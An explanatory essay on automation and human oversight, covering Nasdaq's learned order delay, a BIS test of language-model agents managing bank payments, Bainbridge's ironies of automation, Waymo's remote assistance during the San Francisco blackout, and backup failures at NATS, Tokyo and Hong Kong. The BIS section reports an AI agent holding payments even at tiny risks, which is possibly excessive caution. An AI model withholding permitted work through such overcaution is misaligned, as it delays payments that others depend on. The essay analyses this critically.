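Some financial software now changes its own settings within fixed limits. The stock exchange Nasdaq offers an order type meant to protect patient investors, such as pension funds, from faster traders who would take advantage of them just before a price changes. The order has to wait before it can trade. The wait was half a second in 2018, and Nasdaq cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020. A longer wait protects investors better but makes them miss more trades, and the best length depends on how quickly prices are moving.

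Nasdaq therefore trained a model to set the wait by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that researchers also used to plan neighbourhoods in Beijing. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023) describes what the model may do:

| Part of the design | Rule |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.25 milliseconds for every stock |
| How often the model may act | Every 30 seconds, separately for each stock |
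| Choices | Leave the wait alone, or raise or lower it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds |
| Normal range | 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds |
| Fallback | 12 milliseconds |

The model uses 142 kinds of data, and its goal combines the share of orders that lead to a trade with how far the price moves against the investor afterwards. Even if the model made a bad choice every time, it would need five changes to get from one end of the range to the other.

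A simpler rule can trigger the fallback, a wait of 12 milliseconds. Whenever the best available prices change, the software measures how much the midpoint between them has varied over the past three seconds. If this exceeds a threshold, the software raises the wait to 12 milliseconds immediately, rather than at the model's next decision, and keeps it there for at least three-quarters of a second. The same wait applies after a trading halt and whenever the model fails to send a decision. This fallback is slightly more cautious than the fixed wait that the model replaced.

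The software sets the threshold each day so that the rule would have treated the stock as unstable for about 1 percent of the previous day. This is a weakness after a very turbulent day, because the threshold will be high and prices will have to move further the next day to trigger the protection. Learned baselines for server traffic have the same problem, since abnormal traffic becomes part of the baseline.

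Nasdaq retrains the model every week while the market is closed, and uses the new version only if it performs better. Nasdaq needs the SEC's approval to change the range, the size of the steps or the kinds of data, but not the weights the model gives to the data. It must keep every old version and warn traders if it expects retraining to change either measure by 10 percent or more.

Several commenters objected that investors could not understand the order type from Nasdaq's description. The SEC accepted that the model's details were "not readily intelligible" and that its choices were hard to predict, but approved the order type because the limits on those choices were clear. That is reasonable when, at worst, an order waits a couple of milliseconds too long or too short and investors can use another order type. Clear limits would not be a good reason for approval if they were wide enough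 to allow a disaster.

Evidence of the benefit is weaker. In simulations, 20.3 percent more orders led to trades and adverse price moves fell by 11.4 percent. Nasdaq added these figures to report a combined improvement of 31.7 percent, which does not measure anything in itself. The simulations used data from early 2022 for 380 of the 6,257 stocks, although those 380 accounted for about two-thirds of the order type's volume.

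### An AI agent managing a bank's payments

Large payments between banks usually go through systems that settle each one immediately and finally, using money held at the central bank. A bank's cash manager decides how much money to set aside in the morning and which payments to send first. Setting aside too much is expensive, but if the manager sets aside too little, payments have to wait, and other banks that were counting on them may have to delay their own.

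Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, tested whether a language model could make these decisions. They described simple situations to OpenAI's o3 model, asked what it would do, and ran each test ten times. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published the paper, but the views are Aldasoro and Desai's own.

| Situation | The agent's usual choice | Runs with that choice |
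|---|---|---|
| It has $10 and two $1 payments to send. An urgent $10 payment may come next. | Hold both small payments | 10 |
| It has $10 and payments of $1 and $2 to send. There is a 90 percent chance of receiving $2 now and a 50 percent chance of an urgent $10 payment next. | Send $1 and hold $2 | 9 |
| It must set aside money at a cost of 1.5 percent. A $5 payment is due, then probably an urgent $10 one. In each period it has a 99 percent chance of receiving $5. | Set aside $5 | 8 |

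Aldasoro and Desai conclude that the agent closely follows prudent cash management, though they call its second choice not fully optimal. The agent sent the $1 payment and held back the $2 payment, which gave it no extra protection. Whether it sent $1 and had $9 left or sent $2 and had $8 left, it could make the urgent payment only if the expected $2 arrived. The agent made this choice nine times in ten, so its consistency is not evidence that the choice was right.

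In the third situation, the agent made a sensible choice based on faulty reasoning. It calculated a 0.045 percent chance of having to borrow, assuming this would happen only if neither expected payment arrived. But one missing payment would leave it short of the urgent $10, and the chance of that is about 1.8 percent, or 40 times higher. Setting aside $5 is still cheaper on average than setting aside $10, so the mistake did no harm here, but it could easily do harm if borrowing were very expensive.

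The agent was also very cautious. In the first situation, it held both small payments in all ten runs even when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5 percent, and in seven of ten when the chance was 0.1 percent. At 0.1 percent, holding them makes sense only if failing to make the urgent payment is at least 1,000 times as costly as delaying the two small ones. The question did not give those costs, so the agent may have been prudent, or it may have hardly used the probability.

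In another test, an agent based on a newer model, GPT-5, completed an online form with similar questions and some suspicious requests. One request involved several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent $1 million to $5 million. The agent tended to refer such cases to a person. This is encouraging, but the form asked whether to flag a payment, which was itself a hint that something might be wrong.

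Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that these were simplified situations with a single agent, which considered only its own bank's costs. They expect such agents to do worse in crises unlike anything in their data, and recommend keeping a person involved. They also word the summary of the later journal version more cautiously, asking whether models can "assist with" these tasks. In the earlier summary, they asked whether an agent could "perform" them.

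### When many agents make the same choice

A cautious choice by one bank can be harmful if every bank makes it. Suppose ten banks are arranged in a circle, and each has $10 and owes the next bank two payments of $1. If they all pay at once, each sends $2, receives $2 and still has $10 for an emergency. If they all hold their payments in case something urgent comes up, all 20 payments are stuck and none of the banks is safer. In the first BIS test the agent held its payments every time, so ten banks relying on it would probably all hold theirs.

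People can cause the same gridlock, so some payment systems already require banks to send a set share of their payments by certain times of day. AI could make gridlock more likely if many banks use the same few models, because their decisions would be less independent.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar trading positions and react alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. Aldasoro and Desai also list synchronised behaviour as a risk, along with reliance on a few suppliers. European Union rules on digital resilience also address this reliance on suppliers.

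These warnings rest on limited measurements. In the flash crash, automated systems withdrew from the market together, but they followed fairly simple rules and were not language models. The BIS tests mainly measured how often one model gave the same answer to the same question. Aldasoro and Desai also got consistent results when they tried key situations on GPT-5, but both models come from OpenAI. None of the tests had agents respond to one another's decisions, though *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems* (Danisman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has since studied interacting agents.

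A central bank could start measuring the risk at fairly low cost by testing the agents that banks plan to use. It could give them the same morning's payments and the same bad news, let each respond to what the others send, and count the payments still waiting at noon. Repeating the test with a mixture of models would show whether using different suppliers helps. If most of the agents still held their payments, requiring banks to send a minimum share by noon would protect the system even if nobody could explain why the agents made the same choice.

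## Keeping human supervisors able to step in

Aldasoro and Desai recommend keeping a person involved when an AI agent manages a bank's payments, and most operators of automated systems plan for similar supervision. A supervisor watches the system, or waits for it to request help, and can approve, correct or stop its actions. This works only if the supervisor notices a problem, still knows how to handle it, and isn't already busy with other requests.

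### The work that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why it is hard to keep human supervisors able to step in. It is mainly about industrial plants where computers handled normal running and operators took over when something went wrong. Designers of such plants often thought of operators as unreliable and tried to remove them, but they could automate only the tasks they knew how to specify. The operators were left with the other tasks, often the hardest ones, and now did less of the everyday work that would have prepared them.

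Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when the plant is already behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual. If a reading then looks odd, they can't easily tell whether the fault or their own last correction caused it.

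Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience. Even an expert needs time to catch up on a plant's current state. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who has to take over in an emergency has no such time to prepare.

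### Missed failures and lost skills

People are also bad at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happened. Automatic alarms can detect the faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

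Later, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how often people catch automation's mistakes. Volunteers did two flight-simulator tasks by hand while software monitored the gauges for faults. They noticed about 33 percent of the faults the software missed when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82 percent when its reliability kept changing. People did much better when they had only the gauges to watch. People therefore check software less closely when it performs consistently, especially if they are busy with other tasks.

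Evidence on lost skill is more mixed. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. This suggests that practising hand-flying is not enough if pilots still leave the mental tasks to the computer.

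A recent study of doctors provides similar evidence. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

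Planting wrong proposals and counting how many a reviewer catches also tests attention, but Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a computer if somebody artificially raises its failure rate. A sensible compromise is to keep the tests rare and tell reviewers afterwards which errors were planted.

### How a robotaxi gets human help

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, avoids much of the attention problem because its remote assistants do not watch cars continuously. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (McNamara, 2026), a car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a request to a pool of assistants. One of them answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether to use the advice. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the assistant then returns to the pool.

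The assistants cannot steer the cars. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle, and the assistants need a separate certificate for each type of request. A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions and the police. McNamara also writes that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines.

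A steady flow of requests keeps these assistants alert and in practice, which the operators Bainbridge described often were not. But each assistant sees only a few seconds of one car's journey at a time, so dozens of cars could have the same problem without anyone in the pool noticing.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car requested confirmation from an assistant and waited at the junction for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

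Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Cars waiting for answers stood still at junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM and began parking cars or calling them back to their depot.

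By then the city was trying to reach Waymo. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 PM the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine headed to a fire. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo later told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

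### Counting cars and counting stops

SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

The figure of 1,500 counts stoppages, since Waymo's filing lists only 829 cars that spent some time in the area between noon and 11 PM. It lists 1,593 stoppages, or nearly two per car. The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and the remainder is consistent with the authority's count of 63 retrievals.

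The stoppages include cars caught in ordinary congestion or behind other stationary vehicles, so not all of them happened at dark signals. Even if they had, there would have been fewer than one stoppage for every four dark signals crossed. But a two-minute stop and a 40-minute stop count the same, and one car stopped in front of an ambulance can do more harm than a hundred waiting on quiet streets.

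Accounts of the cause also differ. In the first days, experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to the assistants. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* describes a lost connection too. Waymo instead blames the number of requests. The difference matters because extra assistants cannot help a car that has no signal. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or how long the cars waited for answers, so outsiders cannot tell how much each problem contributed.

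### Why average demand is a poor guide to staffing

Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose each of 10,000 robotaxis needs help about once every ten hours, for a total of about 17 requests a minute. Forty supervisors who each take 30 seconds per request can handle 80 a minute, nearly five times the normal number.

A blackout then raises requests to 100 a minute. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 requests are waiting. A new request takes 600 ÷ 80 = 7.5 minutes to reach a supervisor, although answering it still takes only 30 seconds.

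In ordinary months, this team's manager could reasonably think it was too large. If cars run into trouble independently, the number of requests per minute usually stays within about eight of the average and is rarely more than 30. Twenty supervisors could handle 40 a minute, and passengers would hardly notice the difference. But in the blackout, the queue for those twenty would grow by 60 requests a minute. After half an hour, 1,800 requests would be waiting, and a new one would wait 45 minutes.

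When a fleet doubles, the company needs fewer spare supervisors per car in normal conditions, because the number of independent requests for help varies less relative to its average. This doesn't hold during a blackout, because twice as many cars reach dark traffic signals at the same time.

The queue can also make itself longer, because a stalled car blocks others, which may then need help too. Repeated requests similarly keep an overloaded computer service from recovering. The queue eventually stops growing because a car that is already waiting sends no new request, but by then much of the fleet is stopped in the road.

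Waymo's real capacity is unknown, but the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate. If all 70 assistants were free and took 30 seconds per request, they could answer 140 requests a minute. If all 829 cars were on the road at once, they would reach that limit by each sending about one request every six minutes. The assistants also helped cars in other cities, so the real margin was probably smaller.

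### What Waymo disclosed and what it withheld

Waymo at first treated even the number of stoppages as confidential. When a judge asked about it in January 2026, the company's lawyer declined to give it in public, according to the transcript of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). Waymo released the figure three weeks later.

At a hearing in San Francisco on 2 March, Waymo apologised for the disruption and took responsibility for the poor communication. But SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, what the ratio of remote assistants to cars was, or when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster. The figures Waymo had already published in February work out to an average of one assistant to 43 cars, but that average is little help in judging how the assistants would cope with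 an emergency. The city would learn more from how many requests they can answer in a minute and the most they have ever received.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies the office questioned, including Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, refused to disclose how often people help their cars. Waymo argues that this data would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. That is a fair reason to withhold detailed logs from the public, but a regulator could examine them in confidence and publish only whether the company passed a test of its peak capacity.

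Waymo has described its changes more openly. An alert now goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so staff can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars with this information need not contact an assistant at dark signals. Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling urgent problems first.

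These changes address the December failure, but other events can also stop many cars at once. During the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, Waymo cars were part of another gridlock in San Francisco. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that idling cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies (ABC7 News, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, floods stalled several more cars (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026).

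Neither event is known to have overloaded the assistants. A blackout marker would not have helped with flat batteries or deep water, but an alert triggered by the number of stopped cars, whatever the cause, would cover more cases. It would work even for faults nobody had foreseen, as a trading firm's loss limit does.

### Remedies and their costs

The table applies several remedies to the invented fleet and shows the position half an hour after the surge begins.

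| Remedy | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 7.5 minutes | Blocked streets |
| Twenty extra supervisors start after 15 minutes | None | Seconds | Pay and training for people on call |
| Cars send 30 percent fewer requests | None | Seconds | Nobody checks some difficult decisions |
| The most urgent tenth of requests go first | 600 | Seconds if urgent, 8.6 minutes if not | Longer waits for the rest, and mistakes about urgency |
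| Half the cars park after ten minutes | None | Seconds | Cancelled rides, and a need for safe places to park |

Surge staff are the most flexible remedy because they can help with problems that nobody predicted. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that she and Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles, also favour extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. But people who work only in emergencies will be out of practice, as Bainbridge would predict. A company could instead train employees from other departments and have each answer live requests for a few hours every month.

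Triage takes few resources and protects ambulances from delays even when the queue of requests is long. But it depends on reliably recognising urgent requests, and a car may not detect that it is blocking a fire station. City dispatchers often know when this happens, so they need a line with its own staff. A supervisor at the March hearing said that state law will require an answer within 30 seconds.

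Parking cars early is the surest way to reduce demand. In its letter to Senator Markey, Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers requests to another centre. But somebody has to cancel rides before the streets are blocked, when doing so may still look excessive. A limit agreed in advance, such as an average wait of one minute, would make the decision easier.

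Drills show whether these plans work together. Axios reports that Koopman urged Waymo to hold mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials. A useful drill would send the assistants as many requests as a real disaster would, while the fire department calls the hotline. It would take staff away from other work, and it could not include faults nobody had imagined. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies rather than set responses, and thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

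She suggested that people who run plants, networks or traffic signals take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. This can add little delay. Suppose software fixes a common fault in one minute and an engineer takes 12 minutes. If each of 12 engineers fixes one such fault by hand every month, 144 faults a year take 11 minutes longer each, which adds up to about 26 hours. That delay is reasonable for keeping 12 people in practice, provided that none of the faults is dangerous. Robotaxi assistants can't practise this way because they never drive the cars, so they depend on simulations and live requests.

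Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. That investment is hard to justify in a budget, since the system's success makes the operators look unnecessary.

### Whether cars should ask for less help

Another response to the blackout was to fault the confirmations themselves. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human involvement would make robotaxis safer. He argued that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and that people distrust the machines even though they now drive better than humans do.

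Some evidence supports him. The cars managed the first hours of the blackout without notable trouble, and they normally resolve most requests before an assistant answers, so many of the confirmations may have added little. Assistants also make mistakes, and although the cars can reject bad advice, they don't always do so. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from an assistant.

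McNamara reports that over 127 million miles, Waymo's robotaxis had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. The comparison comes from Waymo, and because the robotaxis could call for help, it cannot show whether they would be safer with less help. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the proper question is whether the car and its remote assistants are acceptably safe together.

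Waymo could test Riggs's claim with its own logs. For each kind of request, it could compare the car's plan with the assistant's advice and have independent reviewers judge which was safer. If assistants almost never improved on the car's plan at dark signals, the confirmations there would only cause delay. Confirmations might still be useful at an accident scene, where a police officer's gestures can be hard for software to interpret.

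I think Waymo was right to reduce the confirmations for dark traffic signals, because an answer that takes several minutes is little use and a stationary car can block an ambulance. But the company expects requests per mile to keep falling and plans to adjust its staffing to match. If better software halves the requests and Waymo halves the number of assistants, the remaining assistants will stay in practice, but only half as many will be on duty when the next citywide failure stops the cars.

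## Backups and manual operation when the automation fails

Remote assistants can free a stuck robotaxi, but they may not always be available, so designers also have to decide what a system should do when it cannot continue without help. It can switch to a backup (failover), change to a simpler fallback mode, often operated by hand, or enter a safe state, such as a stopped vehicle or a halted market.

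A system may try these responses in turn. If the web shop's database fails, the shop might switch to a second database. If that fails too, the shop could take orders without checking the stock, and close the checkout only if it cannot store orders at all. Each response depends on conditions that are easy to overlook until it is needed.

| Response | What it depends on | Where this went wrong |
|---|---|---|
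| Failover | The backup is free of the original fault, has the data it needs, and takes over when it should | Britain 2023, Hong Kong 2019, Tokyo 2020 |
| Fallback mode | People and equipment can do enough of the work for long enough | Britain 2023 |
| Safe state | The system can enter the state whatever has failed, nobody comes to harm there, and operators know how to leave it | Tokyo 2020, Wuhan 2026 |

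### A backup that made the same mistake

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, the software that processes airlines' flight plans failed at NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, appointed a panel whose *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) is the main account of the incident.

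At 08:32 the software received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and began to work out which part of the route lay in British airspace. It found the entry point correctly, then looked for the exit. Eurocontrol, the European body that distributes flight plans, had added waypoints (named positions along the route), and the software accepted an exit point only if it also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates for this reason but accepted the third, Deauville in France, because its code, DVL, was in the original plan. In that plan DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace long before entering it.

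The software disconnected itself to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup took over immediately, received the same plan, hit the same error and disconnected as well. All this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which would have helped in a fire or a power cut, but it ran the same software on the same kind of hardware.

Restarting the software did not help. Another system kept each flight plan in a queue until the software confirmed that it had finished with the plan. Whenever engineers reconnected the two systems, the queue resent the same plan and the software shut down again. NATS reports that its engineers contacted the manufacturer at 12:39 and that by 12:58 the manufacturer had told them how to move the plan out of the way. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, nearly six hours after the failure.

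NATS had told the manufacturer that the software must handle duplicate codes, but the programmers left out that part of the logic. The failure also required several other unusual features in the same flight plan, and the software had processed over 15 million plans without encountering that combination. This record was good evidence that the software could handle ordinary plans, but not that the backup could handle a plan that had just stopped the main system.

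The panel thought the software should have set the troublesome flight plan aside and carried on. NATS replied that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were at fault, and the manufacturer added that losing a plan is risky because later messages amend earlier ones. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have kept the plan from reaching the backup. One possible compromise is for the backup to hold back only the plan that stopped the main system, alert a person to enter that flight by hand, and shut down if a second plan causes trouble.

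### Sixty flight plans an hour

With both systems off, staff had to type in the flight plans. The software handled 700 to 800 an hour at busy times, while people at the seven available terminals could enter about 60. NATS had provided those terminals for correcting the few plans that the software rejected.

Four hours of stored flight data gave the staff some time. But the data went out of date as flights changed their routes and times, and the typists had to give priority to aircraft already in the air. NATS therefore limited how many flights could enter British airspace, and tightened the limit twice.

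| Limit in force from | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 |
| 12:30 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 30 |

The last figure is half the nominal typing rate of 60 plans an hour, so anyone who had relied on the nominal rate would have expected the fallback to support twice as many flights as it did.

No safety incidents resulted, so the fallback served its most important purpose, but it did much less to spare travellers disruption. The CAA estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, some 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

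NATS calculated that about 200 extra staff, on duty around the clock for the seven busiest months, could match 80 percent of the software's output for £10.75 million a year. They would pay for themselves if such a failure happened every seven to nine years and they prevented all the losses. This one happened in the software's fifth year. The cost argument against them is therefore weaker than it looks, although one failure is a poor guide to how often such failures happen.

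NATS's other argument is more convincing. NATS expects that many people typing flight plans would make more errors, which could endanger aircraft. They would also get little practice, because NATS would hardly ever need them. The panel accepted that full manual cover was not justified, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements that would postpone or reduce the limits on flights.

### The switch that did not happen in Tokyo

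In Britain, the system switched to its backup, which then failed. At the Tokyo Stock Exchange on 1 October 2020, a working backup did not take over. The *Investigation Report* (2020), by four outside directors of Japan Exchange Group, the exchange's parent company, traces the problem to one setting.

The exchange's trading system kept shared files on a pair of storage devices, and the second was supposed to take over if the first failed. The devices checked their connection every half second, and if these "heartbeats" stopped, the second device would take over 15 seconds later. A failing device could also send a "panic" message, which would let the second take over at once.

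A setting called "On Panic" controlled the immediate switch. The exchange kept it off because, according to the manual, the 15-second switch would still work. That was true of an older model. In the newer model, if the setting was off and a panic message arrived before the heartbeats stopped, neither switch would happen. The supplier had changed how the device behaved without correcting the manual, and the exchange had carried the old setting over to its new system.

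Before the system went live, the exchange and Fujitsu, which built it, tested the switch by cutting off the heartbeats, and the second device took over. At 07:04 on 1 October a memory card in the first device failed, and the device sent a panic message. The second device did not take over, although the exchange had specified a switch within 30 seconds. Engineers had no prepared procedure for forcing a switch, so they tried a series of commands until one worked at 09:26, two hours and 22 minutes after the fault.

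### Why the exchange stayed shut all day

Meanwhile, the exchange was struggling to stop trading. It had three ways to order a suspension, including an emergency one for when the normal screens were unavailable, but all three relied on the failed storage. At 08:54, six minutes before the market was due to open, engineers cut the network connection to brokers instead.

This blocked new orders but left the trading program running. The exchange had been accepting orders since 08:00, and at 09:00 the program began matching them. Brokers received no confirmations, although some data about the trades reached the market for about a minute. At 09:11 the exchange announced that the trades were invalid.

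Once the storage was working again, the exchange could have reconnected the brokers and resumed trading. The brokers' systems would then have received confirmations of the invalid trades, and some could have updated customers' balances to match. Prices would also have started from levels set by those trades.

The alternative was to restart the trading system, which nobody had tried even on a test system. A restart would have erased both the trades and the orders, but the brokers' own systems would still have listed those orders as sent, and many brokers had no tested way to send them again. The firms that told the exchange they could do so accounted for only about 38 percent of trading by value, below the 50 percent the contingency plan called for, and all of them were foreign. Online brokers said they could not take part, so most small investors would have been unable to trade while prices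 moved.

The exchange therefore cancelled the day's trading and opened normally the next morning. The directors found this decision reasonable, and the 38 percent figure supports that view. They also concluded that trading might have resumed the same day if the exchange had agreed a restart procedure with brokers and tested it. This criticism deserves more weight because the directors sat on the parent company's board and relied on the company's own account.

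The Tokyo Stock Exchange had criteria for suspending the market after a technical failure but almost none for reopening it. The directors partly blamed the system's slogan, "Never Stop", for the assumption that orders had to be accepted at 08:00 whatever was wrong. If the exchange had refused orders that morning, restarting would have been much simpler.

### A standby computer with missing data

On 18 March 2019, Hong Kong's railway operator, MTR, was testing a new signalling system on the Tsuen Wan line when the standby took over without some of the data it needed. At about three in the morning, two trains collided at a crossover, a junction where trains can change tracks. The trains carried no passengers, and one driver had a minor leg injury, according to the South China Morning Post's *Commuters face another day of MTR service delays*. Service between two busy stations stopped for two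 days.

Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD) investigated and found that the contractor had made a programming error while correcting the new software. When control passed from the main computer to a standby, the system failed to set up the data for the crossover. The automatic protection therefore could not prevent two trains from entering the crossover at the same time, according to the official summary, *Train collision probe completed* (2019).

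The standby was "warm". A hot standby continually copies the main computer's data and can take over almost immediately, but it may copy corrupt data too. A warm standby is switched on but has to load or rebuild some of its data when it takes over. This can protect it from corruption, but the software may leave something out. Tang (2019), a blogger who summarised the findings, writes that the main computer, a hot standby and the warm standby all had the same hardware and common software. Even identical programs can behave differently if they hold different data.

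If the standby had failed to start, the problem would at least have been obvious. To catch missing data, the standby could check its list of crossovers against a separately stored map of the track before letting any train move. If a crossover was missing, it could keep trains away from that part of the line and alert the control room.

### When stopping is not safe

A stopped train is fairly safe because signals hold back the trains behind it, but a car stopped in a traffic lane has no such protection. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis halted in traffic in Wuhan, much as Waymo's cars had done in San Francisco three months earlier.

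The danger from stopped cars depends on where they stop and how many stop at once, whatever the cause. Other drivers can usually get around one stopped car, but a hundred can block the roads that ambulances and recovery crews need. If five crews each take half an hour to move a car, clearing 100 cars takes ten hours, even if no crew gets stuck in traffic.

A robotaxi therefore needs more than one safe state. If its sensors, steering and brakes still work, it should be able to reach the roadside without a mobile connection or a central server. It should stop in its lane only when moving would be more dangerous. Pulling over is also risky because the car has to cross other traffic, and some streets have nowhere to pull over. The company can limit how many cars a failure affects by installing new software on a few at a time and by not relying on one server for the whole fleet.

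Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air when a system fails. When the British flight-plan software shut itself down, flights already in the air stayed safe only because stored data and staff entering flight plans manually could support them.

### What a shared fault does to the odds

Operators often justify a backup by multiplying probabilities. Suppose each of two systems fails on 1 day in 1,000, and engineers repair every failure the same day. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same day is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million, which is about once in 2,700 years.

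If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both systems, such as a bug in shared software, these failures alone will disable both on 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. That is about 100 times as often as if the two systems failed independently.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both systems fail on | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day in 1,000,000 | 2,700 years |
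| 1 percent | 1 day in 91,000 | 250 years |
| 10 percent | 1 day in 9,900 | 27 years |
| 50 percent | 1 day in 2,000 | 5.5 years |
| All | 1 day in 1,000 | 2.7 years |

Adding a third identical system barely changes the 27 years if the common causes stop all three. The operator would gain far more by reducing the share of common causes from 10 percent to 1 percent.

The switch between the systems can also fail, as it did in Tokyo. If one failure in ten disables both systems, complete outages occur 27 years apart on average. If the switch also fails one time in 20 when the backup is healthy, the average falls to about 19 years.

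These numbers are invented, and real operators seldom know what share of failures have a common cause, because complete failures are so rare. They can estimate it roughly by reviewing failures of single components and asking whether the same cause would have stopped the other system too. A software bug, a wrong setting or an unusual piece of data could easily have done so, while a worn-out disk or a burnt-out power supply probably would not.

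### Tests that would have found the faults

The calculation also assumes that engineers notice a broken backup on the day it breaks, but a backup can stay broken for months without anyone knowing. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking each day and only a test reveals the fault, it will be broken about 16 percent of the time with yearly tests and 1.5 percent with monthly ones.

A live switchover drill moves real work to the backup. Some operators could go further and swap the two systems' roles every week, to test regularly that each can do the job. The kind of failure a drill imitates matters as much as how often operators run it. The table shows the likely result of four tests in each of the three failures.

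| Test | British flight plans | Tokyo storage | Hong Kong signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the main system | Misses the fault, because the backup starts normally | Misses it, because the switch works when heartbeats simply stop | Finds it, if testers check the crossover |
| Make the main system report each type of fault | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it only if the standby takes over |
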